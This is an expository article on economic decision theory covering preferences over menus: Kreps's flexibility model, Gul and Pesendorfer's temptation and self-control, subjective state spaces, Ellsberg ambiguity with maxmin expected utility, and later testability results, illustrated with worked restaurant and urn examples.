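# Preferences over menus: temptation, two selves and ambiguity

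## Choosing a menu now and an option later

The theory of preferences over menus studies how a person ranks sets of options, called menus, when she knows that she will choose from one of them later. Decision theory mostly studies the later choice, of one option from a set. On the textbook account, a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one inside it, since she can ignore whatever she does not want. Economists have built a family of models to explain why people sometimes prefer the smaller menu. The set-up comes from Kreps (1979), *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, which studies choice among "opportunity sets" from which a person later takes a single object. Kreps was interested in people who value having more options, and the work on temptation applied his framework to people who would rather have fewer.

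Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, introduce their version with an example about lunch. In the morning, a woman is not hungry and would rather have a vegetarian dish than a hamburger at noon. She knows that by noon she will crave the hamburger, so in the morning she may pick a vegetarian restaurant, where hamburgers aren't on the menu. At a restaurant that serves both, she may still order the vegetarian dish, but she has to resist her craving.

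### The two periods

In the first period (the morning), she chooses a menu. In the second period (noon), she chooses one option from that menu and consumes it. If x is the vegetarian meal and y is the hamburger, the vegetarian restaurant is the menu {x}, a hamburger stand is {y}, and a restaurant that serves both is {x, y}. A menu with a single option, like {x}, is called a singleton menu. Choosing a singleton menu commits her, because it leaves nothing to decide at noon.

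The options on a menu are lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with known probabilities, and a meal she is certain to get is a lottery that gives that meal probability one. Lotteries are usually valued by expected utility, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and averages these numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the vegetarian meal has utility 10, fish 6 and the hamburger 2. If the kitchen runs out of vegetables one day in four and serves a hamburger instead, ordering the vegetarian meal has an expected utility of ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 8, so she prefers it to getting fish for certain.

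The menus in this theory contain lotteries because lotteries can be mixed. Combining any two lotteries in different proportions produces all the lotteries that lie between them, which gives the theory a straight-line geometry that a list of dishes lacks. Gul and Pesendorfer credit the idea to an early version of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, which replaced Kreps's menus of sure options with menus of lotteries.

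The theory starts with her morning ranking of menus. The ranking is complete, meaning that she can compare any two menus, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A function U that assigns a number to every menu represents this ranking if she finds A at least as good as B exactly when U(A) ≥ U(B). Most of the work in this field is proving that a ranking satisfies a list of conditions, called axioms, if and only if a function U of a particular form represents it. The form has an interpretation, such as temptation or doubt about one's future tastes, and the axioms show what someone would have to observe in her choices to accept or reject it.

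Dekel and colleagues have in mind an agent who will later choose from the menu, but they do not model her choice at noon explicitly. *Temptation*, a survey of the field by Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), adds a second ranking, of lotteries at the moment of consumption, and connects the two rankings with an axiom called Sophistication. The axiom says that if she strictly prefers a menu after a lottery is added to it, she will choose that lottery over everything else on the menu. A person who joins a gym for visits she never makes violates the axiom, because she valued an option that she does not go on to choose.

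### The standard benchmark

Take someone who feels no temptation and knows what she will want at noon. She values a menu by the best thing on it:

U(A) = the maximum of u(x) over all x in A,

where u is her expected utility for lotteries. With the numbers above, {vegetarian meal, hamburger} is worth 10, {fish, hamburger} is worth 6, and {hamburger} is worth 2.

In the lecture slides *Preference for Commitment*, Dean (2022) considers how adding an option changes a menu's value. If the new option is better than everything already on the menu, this agent will choose it, and the menu's value rises. Otherwise she has no use for it, and the value stays the same, however many such options are added. For example, adding a hamburger to {vegetarian meal} leaves the menu's value at 10.

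Kreps turned the same idea into a condition on the ranking itself: if A is at least as good as B, then the union of A and B is exactly as good as A. Adding options therefore never makes a menu worse. If A contained B and she strictly preferred B, the condition would make their union exactly as good as B. But their union is A, so A would be exactly as good as B, which contradicts her strict preference. Gul and Pesendorfer note that the axioms also imply the formula. If a complete and transitive ranking satisfies Kreps's condition, continuity (small changes to a menu do not make its standing jump) and the Independence axiom described below, it must rank menus by the maximum of some linear u.

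There is no point in studying both periods for a benchmark agent because, as Lipman and Pesendorfer point out, anyone who knows how she chooses from menus can work out how she ranks them. The ranking of menus becomes interesting when it departs from the formula, which it can do in either direction.

A strict preference for {x} over {x, y} is a departure from the benchmark towards smaller menus. No benchmark agent ranks menus this way, because for any u the maximum over {x, y} is at least the utility of x. Strictly preferring a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it is called a preference for commitment. Lipman and Pesendorfer illustrate it with a man who struggles to control his calories. At the table he chooses like any other maximiser whose utility function favours rich food, but when he chooses where to eat, he avoids the places that serve it. Someone who simply enjoys rich food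 would make the same choices at the table but would not avoid those places, so only the choice of menu distinguishes the two men.

A preference for flexibility means strictly preferring a menu to some smaller menu contained in it. Benchmark agents have many such preferences. The woman above prefers {vegetarian meal, hamburger} to {hamburger} because she prefers the vegetarian meal. But she cannot strictly prefer a pair to *each* of its members, because she values a pair exactly as much as its better member. Dean asks his students to choose between {cocoa}, {lemonade} and {cocoa, lemonade}, with the drink to be served on the first of March. A student who strictly prefers the pair to either drink alone presumably does not know which one she will want. This was Kreps's insight, and the theory of uncertain future tastes builds on it. If she takes cocoa on the day, an observer learns that she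 wanted cocoa but not that she had earlier been unsure.

A person may strictly prefer the smaller menu for reasons other than temptation. Dekel and colleagues mention two, the strategic advantage of tying one's own hands and the effort of thinking through a long list. Distinguishing these motives requires further assumptions about the ranking of menus, and most of those assumptions start from an operation on menus.

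### Mixing menus

Two lotteries mix in an obvious way. Half of a vegetarian meal and half of a fish, in this sense, is a fifty-fifty chance of one or the other. To mix two menus, take every option from the first with every option from the second and mix each pair in the same fixed proportion. In symbols, for a proportion α between 0 and 1,

αA + (1 − α)C = all lotteries αx + (1 − α)z, with x from A and z from C.

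Let A be {vegetarian meal, hamburger}, let C be {fish}, and let α be one half. The mixture is then a menu of two lotteries, one giving an even chance of the vegetarian meal or fish and the other an even chance of the hamburger or fish. If C also had two dishes, the mixture would contain four lotteries, one for each pairing. The mixture is itself a menu from which she will choose one lottery at noon, not a coin toss between the two restaurants.

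Mixing a menu with itself can add options. For example, mixing {x, y} with itself in equal parts gives a menu containing x, y and the fifty-fifty gamble between them.

Under the benchmark, the value of a mixed menu is the weighted average of the values of the menus being mixed. In the example, the two mixed lotteries are worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 and ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4, so the mixed menu is worth 8, which is the average of the two menus' values, 10 and 6. This happens because the mixed menu pairs every option in A with every option in C, so its best lottery mixes the best of A with the best of C. A function U with the property that U(αA + (1 − α)C) = αU(A) + (1 − α)U(C) is called linear.

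### Independence and its justification

The axiom behind linearity is Independence, under which mixing two menus with the same third menu, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. Formally, if she strictly prefers menu A to menu B, then for any menu C and any α strictly between 0 and 1, she strictly prefers αA + (1 − α)C to αB + (1 − α)C.

This axiom resembles the independence axiom of expected utility theory, but that one applies to mixtures of lotteries, and its defence does not automatically carry over to sets. Gul and Pesendorfer defend the version for sets in much the same way as Dekel and colleagues, with an argument in two parts.

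She compares two coin tosses, each made in the morning before she orders. The first sends her to restaurant A on heads and to café C, which serves only fish, on tails. The second replaces A with restaurant B. Both lead to the café on tails, so the café should not affect the comparison, and if she prefers A to B she should prefer the first toss to the second. This is ordinary independence, applied to lotteries whose prizes are menus.

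In the mixture αA + (1 − α)C, the coin instead lands *after* she orders. Suppose A again offers the vegetarian meal and the hamburger. At noon, she has to place an order that covers both outcomes of the toss: "vegetarian if heads, fish if tails", or "hamburger if heads, fish if tails". These two plans are the two lotteries in the mixed menu. If she is sure that her tastes at noon, whatever they turn out to be, will obey ordinary independence, she will choose the first plan exactly when she would have chosen the vegetarian meal had the coin already come up heads. She therefore ends up with the same chances of the same meals whether the coin lands before or after she orders. If she does not care when it lands, the mixture is as good to her as the toss between restaurants, and Independence for menus follows from the first part of the argument.

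Dekel and colleagues stress that this is a normative argument about what a rational agent would do, even if she cannot list the circumstances that will shape her later tastes. For someone who feels temptation, indifference to timing is a stronger assumption than it looks. With the early toss, she is tempted by a certain hamburger half of the time, while with the late toss she is always tempted, but only by a half chance of a hamburger. Independence requires the two to be equally bad on average. Models in which self-control gets disproportionately harder as temptation grows therefore drop the axiom.

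If a ranking of menus is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies Independence, it can be represented by a linear U, as Gul and Pesendorfer show in proving their main theorem. Applied to singleton menus, U gives an ordinary expected utility function, u(x) = U({x}), which ranks lotteries as a decision maker would if she could bind herself to one of them. Gul and Pesendorfer call it the commitment utility. Independence does not require larger menus to be better or worse than smaller ones, so it is compatible with a preference for commitment or for flexibility. Models differ in what they add to Independence. Adding Kreps's condition on unions gives the benchmark, and adding a weaker condition gives the self-control formula.

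### Acts and ambiguity

So far every probability has been known. A lottery has stated odds, and a person who doubts her own future tastes can still compute the odds of each meal. But often the odds are unknown. The standard illustration is a thought experiment in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are red or black. One holds exactly 50 of each colour. The other may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100, and the subject has no further information. She bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random from one of the urns, and wins $100 if she is right and nothing otherwise. Subjects typically don't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but most prefer to bet on the known urn, whether the colour is red or black. Ellsberg reported that a small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, and that some people were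 indifferent throughout. He admitted that he had gathered his many responses "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but added that an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman strongly supported the indifference between colours.

No probability can account for the majority's answers. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn must think the probability of red from the unknown urn is less than one half. If she also prefers to bet on black from the known urn, she must think the same of black. But one of the two colours has to come out, so their probabilities must add up to one. Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for the quality that probabilities leave out, and it now means uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown. He was challenging the theory of Leonard Savage, a statistician whose axioms imply that a rational person acts as if she assigned a probability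 to every event. Ellsberg claimed that many reasonable people, on reflection, do not want to obey those axioms in cases like this one. He also reported a rival explanation, favoured by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that people may just need more practice at obeying them.

Describing such bets requires states and acts. A state is one way things could turn out, here the colour of the ball drawn from the unknown urn. An act assigns a lottery to each state. "Bet on red" gives $100 for sure in the red state and $0 for sure in the black state. A bet on the known urn gives an even chance of $100 in both states, because the ball from the unknown urn doesn't affect it. An act that gives the same lottery in every state, as this one does, is a constant act.

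Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, proposed a rule for choosing among acts. The subject knows too little about the unknown urn to settle on one probability, or prior, so she considers a whole set of them. She computes the expected utility of an act under each prior in the set and values the act by the lowest result. In symbols, with P for the set of priors,

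V(f) = the minimum, over all p in P, of the expected utility of act f under p.

Under maxmin expected utility, she picks the act whose minimum expected utility over the priors in P is highest. When P contains only one prior, this rule is ordinary expected utility.

Let $100 have utility 100 and $0 utility 0, and suppose her set contains every chance of red from 0.3 to 0.7. Expected utility is linear in the chance of red, so its minimum is always at one end of the range.

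| Act | If the chance of red is 0.3 | If the chance of red is 0.7 | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red, unknown urn | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Bet on black, unknown urn | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Bet on either colour, known urn | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half red, half black, unknown urn | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the first three rows, the decision maker gives the majority's answers. She is indifferent between colours within each urn and prefers the known urn whichever colour she bets on. Under this rule, no set of priors can produce the minority's answers, because the lowest chance of red and the lowest chance of black would both have to exceed one half, and they never add up to more than one.

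The last row is a mixture of two acts, which combines the lotteries they give in each state. Mixing half a bet on red with half a bet on black gives an even chance of $100 whether the ball is red or black, so the unknown proportion no longer matters. A mixture that reduces the dependence on the unknown state in this way is a hedge, and here it raises the value from 30 to 50. Ellsberg saw that something similar could upset his experiment. He observed in a footnote that his subjects never got to choose colour and urn together, and that if they could, they might toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn.

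Hedging also breaks the ordinary independence axiom for acts. Suppose a bet on the known urn is worth 50 and a bet on red from the unknown urn is worth 30, and each is mixed half and half with a bet on black from the unknown urn. The first mixture is worth 40, because half of it is an unhedged bet on black. The second is the perfect hedge and is worth 50. The ranking has flipped, although both bets were mixed with the same third bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore use a weaker axiom, certainty-independence, which requires independence only for mixtures with constant acts, since these cannot hedge anything. They add uncertainty aversion, which requires that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. They prove that her ranking satisfies these two axioms and is complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic (an act that is at least as good in every state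 is at least as good overall) exactly when she follows the maxmin rule for some closed and convex set of priors. Unless she is indifferent among all acts, her ranking determines that set uniquely.

The set, like u, is therefore inferred from her choices. The woman in the table knows that the urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, but her range runs only from 0.3 to 0.7, because she is indifferent between betting on red and a known 30 per cent chance of $100, and likewise for black. A more cautious person with the same information might use the whole range from 0 to 1 and value both bets at nothing. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow the set to be read as the probability distributions that a statistical problem leaves open. On that reading, their axioms lead to the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, who recommended guarding against the worst case when no prior is available.

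Enlarging a menu and enlarging a set of priors have opposite effects. A menu is a set of options from which the agent will choose one, so the benchmark takes a maximum over it. Adding an option can therefore only help the benchmark agent or leave her where she was. A set of priors is a set of beliefs. She does not choose which of them is correct, and the maxmin rule takes a minimum over the set, so adding a belief can only lower the value of an act or leave it unchanged.

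## Utility over menus built from uncertain future tastes

A student might prefer the menu {cocoa, lemonade} to a menu with only one of the drinks. Kreps gave conditions under which she behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. His theorem covers menus drawn from a finite set of options, none of which are lotteries.

### Kreps's axioms and his formula

Kreps replaces the benchmark's condition on unions with two weaker axioms. The first is that a menu is at least as good as any menu it contains, which permits a preference for flexibility but excludes a preference for commitment. The second is that if adding the options in B to menu A makes no difference, then adding them to A ∪ C makes no difference either, for any menu C. In symbols, if A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C, where ∼ means "exactly as good as".

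To see why the second axiom is reasonable, suppose a woman is indifferent between the menus {vegetarian meal} and {vegetarian meal, fish}. Then she cannot imagine being in a mood to prefer the fish. Adding a hamburger to both menus should leave her indifferent, because she would pick the fish out of all three dishes only if she also preferred it to the vegetarian meal.

A complete and transitive ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when a function of the following form represents it:

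U(A) = the sum, over all s in S, of the maximum of w(x, s) over all x in A.

Each s is a subjective state, a possible future taste, and w(x, s) is the utility of option x under that taste. For each taste, she takes the utility of the best option on the menu, then adds these utilities across tastes. The maximum comes before the sum because she expects to know her taste by the time she chooses. If S contains only one taste, the formula reduces to the benchmark.

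Suppose the student considers two tastes equally likely, one favouring the cocoa (a) and the other favouring the lemonade (b). Under each taste, her favourite drink is worth 1 and the other 0.

| Menu | Best option if she wants a | Best option if she wants b | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {b} | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pair is worth twice as much as either drink because it gives her the favourite under both tastes. If she had to name a drink today, she would average first and maximise afterwards, and the pair would be worth only 0.5. (Kreps's formula has no separate place for probabilities, so here the factor of one half goes into the utilities.)

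### Why the tastes are not unique

Dekel and colleagues show why S should not be read as a description of what the student has in mind when the options are sure things. They consider an agent who faces three options and always prefers the longer menu. Either of the following lists of tastes produces her ranking.

| Taste | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
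| First list, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First list, taste 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second list, taste 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second list, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second list, taste 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three options are worth 4, 5 and 6 on the first list and 3, 5 and 6 on the second, so both lists rank menus by size. The lists share no tastes, since every taste on the first has a tie and no taste on the second does. Combining them into a list of six tastes gives the same ranking, so the length of the list cannot measure how uncertain she is.

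The sum is not uniquely determined either. Kreps also considered formulas that combine the best values under each taste using any strictly increasing function, and these represent exactly the same rankings as the sum.

Lotteries let an observer distinguish the two lists. One test compares the menu {a, ½b + ½c}, whose second option is an even chance of b or c, with the same menu plus the lottery ½a + ½b. On the first list, both menus are worth 5, because under every taste the smaller menu already has an option at least as good as the new lottery. On the second list, adding the lottery raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because under taste 2 the lottery is worth 1.5 and each of the old options is worth only 1. An observer who knows how she ranks the two menus can therefore reject at least one of the lists.

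### From menus to support functions

Dekel and colleagues start from this observation. They study menus of lotteries over finitely many prizes and require every future taste to obey expected utility. They also drop Kreps's first axiom, so larger menus can be worse. Their main assumptions are Independence and continuity, and the derivation has three steps.

The first step is to replace the menu with its convex hull, which contains the menu's lotteries and all mixtures of them. With three prizes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the sure prizes, and a menu is a set of points in that triangle. An agent who satisfies Independence must be indifferent between a menu and its hull. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in the *Supplement* to their correction of the paper, prove this without using continuity.

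Their argument can be illustrated with two drinks, a and b. The hull H of the menu {a, b} contains every gamble between a and b. Mixing a equally with the gambles in H gives every gamble whose chance of a is at least one half, and mixing b equally with them gives every gamble whose chance of a is at most one half. Together these gambles make up H, so ½{a, b} + ½H is H. If she strictly preferred {a, b} to H, Independence would require her to strictly prefer ½{a, b} + ½H to ½H + ½H, but both of these menus are H. The same contradiction follows if she strictly prefers H, so she must be indifferent between {a, b} and H.

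The second step describes each menu by the best value it offers under every conceivable taste. A taste s assigns utilities s₁, …, s_K to the K prizes. If a lottery x gives the prizes with probabilities x₁, …, x_K, its expected utility under s is x₁s₁ + … + x_K s_K. The support function of a menu A is then

σ_A(s) = the maximum, over all x in A, of x₁s₁ + … + x_K s_K.

Rescaling a taste's utilities does not change its ranking of lotteries, so Dekel and colleagues fix one scale for each taste. With three prizes, the tastes then form a circle. Each taste is a direction across the triangle, and the support function gives how far the menu extends in that direction. Cutting away the part of the triangle beyond that distance in every direction leaves the menu's hull, so the support function contains everything about the menu that the agent cares about.

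With only two drinks, there are two possible tastes apart from indifference, so two numbers describe any menu. On the scale of the student's example, these are the highest chance of a and the highest chance of b that the menu offers. They are (1, 0) for {a} and (1, 1) for {a, b}. For a menu with a and a fifty-fifty gamble between a and b, they are (1, ½), and she values that menu at their average, 0.75.

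The third step uses the linear U that Independence and continuity guarantee. Under any one taste, the best value on a menu behaves as it does for a benchmark agent, so the support function of a mixed menu is the same mixture of the two menus' support functions. U is therefore also linear as a function of the support function. Dekel and colleagues extend it from support functions to all continuous functions of tastes, and then apply the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result by which a continuous linear function of this kind must be an integral:

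U(A) = ∫ max over x in A of w(x, s) μ(ds).

Here μ is a signed measure, which assigns positive or negative weights to tastes. If there are finitely many tastes, the integral is a weighted sum. A singleton menu contains only one lottery, so no maximisation is needed, and the lottery's commitment utility is the weighted sum of its utilities under the various tastes.

### Positive and negative weights

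Adding an option that is better under some taste than everything already on the menu raises the menu's value if that taste has positive weight and lowers it if the weight is negative. Tastes with positive weight therefore give the agent a reason to want flexibility, and those with negative weight give her a reason to want commitment.

Suppose the woman choosing a restaurant is unsure whether she will want the vegetarian meal or the fish, and would like to avoid hamburgers. We can represent her preferences with three tastes, one for each dish. Under each taste, the corresponding dish is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The tastes for the vegetarian meal and the fish each have weight 0.5, and the taste for the hamburger has weight −0.2.

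| Menu | Value |
|---|---|
| {vegetarian meal} | 0.5 |
| {vegetarian meal, fish} | 1 |
| {vegetarian meal, hamburger} | 0.3 |
| {vegetarian meal, fish, hamburger} | 0.8 |

She strictly prefers the second menu to the first, which Kreps's model allows, and to the fourth, which it does not. Because the formula is linear, adding an even chance of the vegetarian meal or a hamburger to {vegetarian meal, fish} reduces the menu's value from 1 to 0.9, half the reduction from adding a hamburger for certain.

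Independence implies that each taste has the same effect on every menu, so it cannot create a desire for flexibility on one menu and for commitment on another. If the agent also satisfies Kreps's first axiom, no taste has negative weight, and his second axiom follows. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of self-control, one taste has positive weight and another negative.

The negative sign means that she dislikes having the option, whether because of temptation or some other motive for commitment. Dekel and colleagues were mainly interested in unforeseen contingencies, which are circumstances that a person cannot list in advance, although she knows her picture of the future is incomplete. Such a person might still keep her options open, and the theorem describes her as if she had a complete list of the ways she might come to feel. They take no position on whether she actually has such a list in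 mind.

### What the ranking determines

If finitely many tastes that obey expected utility represent the ranking, those tastes are unique, provided that the list omits repetitions and tastes that never affect the ranking. Suppose two lists represent the same ranking but only one contains the taste s. Dekel and colleagues construct a convex menu with a flat edge facing each taste on either list, then extend it slightly past the edge facing s. This raises the best value under s without changing the best value under any other taste, so the list without s implies that the agent is indifferent to the change. If she is always indifferent to such changes, s never affects the ranking and does not belong on the other list either. If she is not, the list without s does not represent her ranking. With infinitely many tastes, the argument determines the list only up to limits of tastes already on it.

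The signs of the weights are also unique, which Kreps's setting cannot guarantee. Dekel and colleagues give an example with sure options in which the same taste has weight 2 in one representation and −1 in another, so an observer could not tell whether it made the agent want more options or fewer. With lotteries, comparisons between people also become meaningful. If Bob strictly gains from an extra set of options whenever Alice does, then every taste with positive weight for Alice has positive weight for Bob.

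This uniqueness depends on requiring tastes to obey expected utility. Dekel and colleagues also prove a version of their result that replaces Independence with the weaker assumption that the agent is indifferent between a menu and its hull. They note that in this version an agent who is certain of her future taste can appear uncertain. If her one taste violates expected utility in a particular way, the representation needs several expected-utility tastes to reproduce it. Independence rules out this case because it requires her ranking of singleton menus to obey expected utility.

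Independence also restricts how she combines the tastes. A cautious student might judge a menu by its value under the taste it satisfies least. She values {a} and {b} at 0, but a fifty-fifty gamble between them at 0.5, because it gives her a chance of her favourite under either taste. The gamble is a hedge, like the mixed bet on the unknown urn, so models with several priors over tastes do not assume Independence.

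The agent's ranking of menus does not determine how likely she thinks each taste is. In the student's example, each taste had probability 0.5 and her favourite drink was worth 1. Suppose instead that the taste for a has probability 0.9 and makes a worth 5/9, while the taste for b has probability 0.1 and makes b worth 5. Probability times worth is still 0.5 for each taste, so every menu has the same value as before. Her choices between menus therefore cannot show whether she thinks both tastes are equally likely or is almost sure she will want cocoa but would care about it only mildly. Only the product of probability and utility scale affects the ranking, so "weight" in this theory does not mean "probability".

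Separating probability from utility scale requires something whose value does not depend on taste, and Dekel and colleagues suggest money. Suppose each lottery determines both a drink and a payment, and the student values money in the same way whatever she wants to drink. Her ranking then shows how much money her favourite drink is worth under each taste. This fixes the utility scales, so what remains of the weights must be probability. Dekel and colleagues sketched this idea but did not find the axioms behind it.

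Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, used outside information instead. In the published version, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the menu can depend on an observable state such as the weather. The weather changes the probabilities of the tastes but not the utilities under them. If there are two tastes and the probabilities of sun and rain are given, the probabilities of the tastes must sum to one both in sun and in rain, which gives two equations for the two unknown scales. The equations have a single solution if the weather changes the odds of the tastes. Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, obtained unique beliefs about future tastes in a model where the agent chooses repeatedly.

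### The 2007 corrigendum

Two of the theorems in the 2001 paper were false as stated. Dekel and colleagues, joined by Todd Sarver, corrected them in 2007.

The first error concerned a representation that combines the tastes by any strictly increasing function, not necessarily a sum. The paper had assumed a weak form of Independence that applied only when adding options to a menu made it strictly better. Jacob Sagi found a counterexample with two tastes. Under the first, the prizes a, b and c are worth 0, 0 and 2, and under the second they are worth 0, 1 and 2. The agent values a menu by multiplying the best values under the two tastes. She therefore values both {a} and {a, b} at 0, whereas a strictly increasing function would give {a, b} a higher value because b is better than a under the second taste. Mixing each menu half and half with {c} raises their values to 1 and 1.5, so she is no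 longer indifferent. Requiring the axiom for indifference as well as for strict preference corrects the error.

The second error affected the additive theorem itself. Extending U to all continuous functions of tastes requires a bound on how fast U can change, and Christopher Chambers pointed out that the original proof had assumed this bound without justification. The corrigendum gives a ranking that satisfies all the original axioms but has no additive representation. It uses a sequence of tastes s₁, s₂, … that approach a taste s*, with sₙ at a distance of 1/n² from it. The value of a menu is the sum, over all n, of its best value under sₙ minus its best value under s*. This sum is finite because the differences shrink fast enough. But an additive representation would need a weight of 1 on every sₙ and a weight of minus infinity on s*, which no measure of the required kind can have.

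The missing condition is Lipschitz continuity, which limits the difference in value between two menus to a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Dekel and colleagues state it as an axiom about the ranking. There must be a good menu and a bad menu such that, for any two menus close together, mixing a little of the good one into the first and the same amount of the bad one into the second makes the first at least as good as the second. The amount needed must shrink in proportion to the distance between the two menus. The axiom is redundant if there are finitely many tastes or if larger menus are never worse, so the error did not affect Kreps's case or the simplest models of temptation.

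### Can choices refute the model?

Gorno (2010), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, returned to Kreps's finite set of sure options and allowed negative weights. He proved that every complete and transitive ranking of the menus then has an additive representation. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, gave a short proof of this result and showed that, with n options, 2(2ⁿ − 1) tastes are always enough.

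The proof builds the tastes from any numbers U(A) that represent the ranking. Each menu B can always be assigned a number h(B) such that U(A) is the sum of h(B) over all menus B that contain A. These numbers can be found by starting with the largest menu and working down to the smaller ones. Each B also gets a taste under which everything in B is worth −1 and everything else is worth 0. The best value of A under this taste is −1 if A lies entirely inside B, and 0 otherwise. Giving the taste a weight of −h(B) therefore adds h(B) to the value of each menu contained in B and nothing to the others. Nehring (1999) had used a version of this technique, called Möbius inversion, to give a simple proof of Kreps's theorem.

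Suppose a person values {a} at 3, {b} at 2 and {a, b} at 1, so she likes having both drinks available least. The construction gives h({a, b}) = 1, h({a}) = 2 and h({b}) = 1. It represents her with a taste for b of weight −2, a taste for a of weight −1, and a third taste, indifference between the drinks, which only adds a constant. One could interpret this as two temptations, but she might equally dislike having to choose, and the formula would be the same.

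If all the data are choices between menus of sure options, the additive model with negative weights rules out only incomplete or intransitive rankings, so a good fit is no evidence that the agent has the tastes in the formula. Kreps's own model is easier to refute, since a single strict preference for {a} over {a, b} contradicts it.

Lotteries make the general model testable because they bring in the Independence axiom. Payró (2019), in *Revealed Preference and the Subjective State Space Hypothesis*, derives a test for a finite number of strict choices between pairs of menus, with each menu replaced by its closed convex hull. An additive representation fits the choices exactly when no mixture of the chosen menus equals the mixture of the rejected menus with the same weights. Suppose someone chooses A over B but also chooses ½B + ½C over ½A + ½C. With weight ⅓ on the first choice and ⅔ on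 the second, the chosen menus and the rejected menus both mix to ⅓A + ⅓B + ⅓C, so no list of tastes can explain both choices. The test is stricter for Kreps's model with lotteries, where no mixture of the chosen menus can be contained in the corresponding mixture of the rejected ones.

When an additive representation fits T such choices, one with at most T tastes fits them as well, so finite data cannot distinguish a finite list of tastes from an infinite one. Finite data also cannot test the continuity axiom that the corrigendum added, because the ranking in the corrigendum's counterexample satisfies Independence, and any finite set of strict choices made according to that ranking therefore passes Payró's test. However, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives conditions under which estimates converge to the person's true ranking as the experimenter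 adds more pairwise choices. The paper applies these conditions to menus, among other things.

Gorno also proved that any ranking of menus of sure options extends to a continuous and linear ranking of menus of lotteries. Dekel and colleagues' use of lotteries therefore does not restrict how people rank menus of sure options. In the published version, Gorno (2016) warns that this may not hold once a model adds further axioms. Models of temptation do add them, usually to limit the number of tastes and the signs of their weights. Kopylov (2009), in *Finite additive utility representations for preferences over menus*, expresses the numbers of positive and negative tastes directly in terms of the ranking, which makes it possible to identify the choices that would contradict a model with one of each.

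## Temptation and the cost of self-control

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, two utility functions determine how a person values a menu. Her commitment utility u ranks options when she can bind herself to one of them in the morning. Her temptation utility v measures how tempting each option is at noon, when she chooses. The value of a menu is

U(A) = (the maximum of u(x) + v(x) over all x in A) − (the maximum of v(y) over all y in A).

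She will choose the option x that reaches the first maximum, and the option y that reaches the second is the most tempting one on the menu. The menu is worth u(x) − (v(y) − v(x)). The difference v(y) − v(x) is her self-control cost, the utility she loses by resisting the most tempting option. The cost is zero if she gives in.

Suppose a salad has a commitment utility of 10 and a temptation utility of 0, and a burger has a commitment utility of 4 and a temptation utility of 5.

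| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| {salad, burger} | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| {burger} | 9 | 5 | 4 |

At the restaurant that serves both, she orders the salad, but resisting the burger carries a self-control cost of 5. If her craving is stronger and the burger's temptation utility is 8, the burger's total is 12 against the salad's 10, so she eats the burger. She then has no self-control cost, but the menu is worth only 4, the same as a burger stand. She is indifferent between the two meals when the burger's temptation utility is 6, which is the difference in their commitment utilities. Adding the burger to the menu never lowers the menu's value by more than 6, because she can always eat it.

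A third dish, a sandwich with a commitment utility of 8 and a temptation utility of 3, shows why the formula needs two separate maxima. Adding it to {salad} lowers the menu's value from 10 to 8, because she will eat the sandwich. But adding it to {salad, burger} raises the value from 5 to 6, because the sandwich is a compromise. It is nearly as good for her as the salad, and choosing it over the burger has a self-control cost of only 2.

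In terms of subjective states, the formula has one taste with positive weight, u + v, and one with negative weight, v. She acts on the positive taste at noon, and it includes some of her craving.

### Set Betweenness

The formula rests on four axioms. Three of them (completeness and transitivity, continuity, and Independence) give a linear U. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, their union is no better than A and no worse than B. Kreps's condition for the benchmark makes the union exactly as good as A, whereas Set Betweenness allows it to be worse. The union can't be better than both menus, so a student who wants to keep both cocoa and lemonade available because she is unsure of her tastes violates the axiom.

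Gul and Pesendorfer derive the axiom from two assumptions about temptation. An option she does not choose can never make her better off, and it can make her worse off only if it is the most tempting one on the menu. Suppose she would choose a salad from the union of A and B, and the most tempting option in the union is a burger. Whichever of A and B offers the salad is at least as good as the union, because she can order the salad there and face no more temptation. Whichever menu offers the burger is no better than the union, because the union offers everything on that menu and the same burger tempts her in both. So if one menu offers the salad and the other the burger, the union lies between them. If a single menu offers both, the union is exactly as good as that menu.

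The argument fails if temptations add up or vary at random, and models that allow for this give up the axiom.

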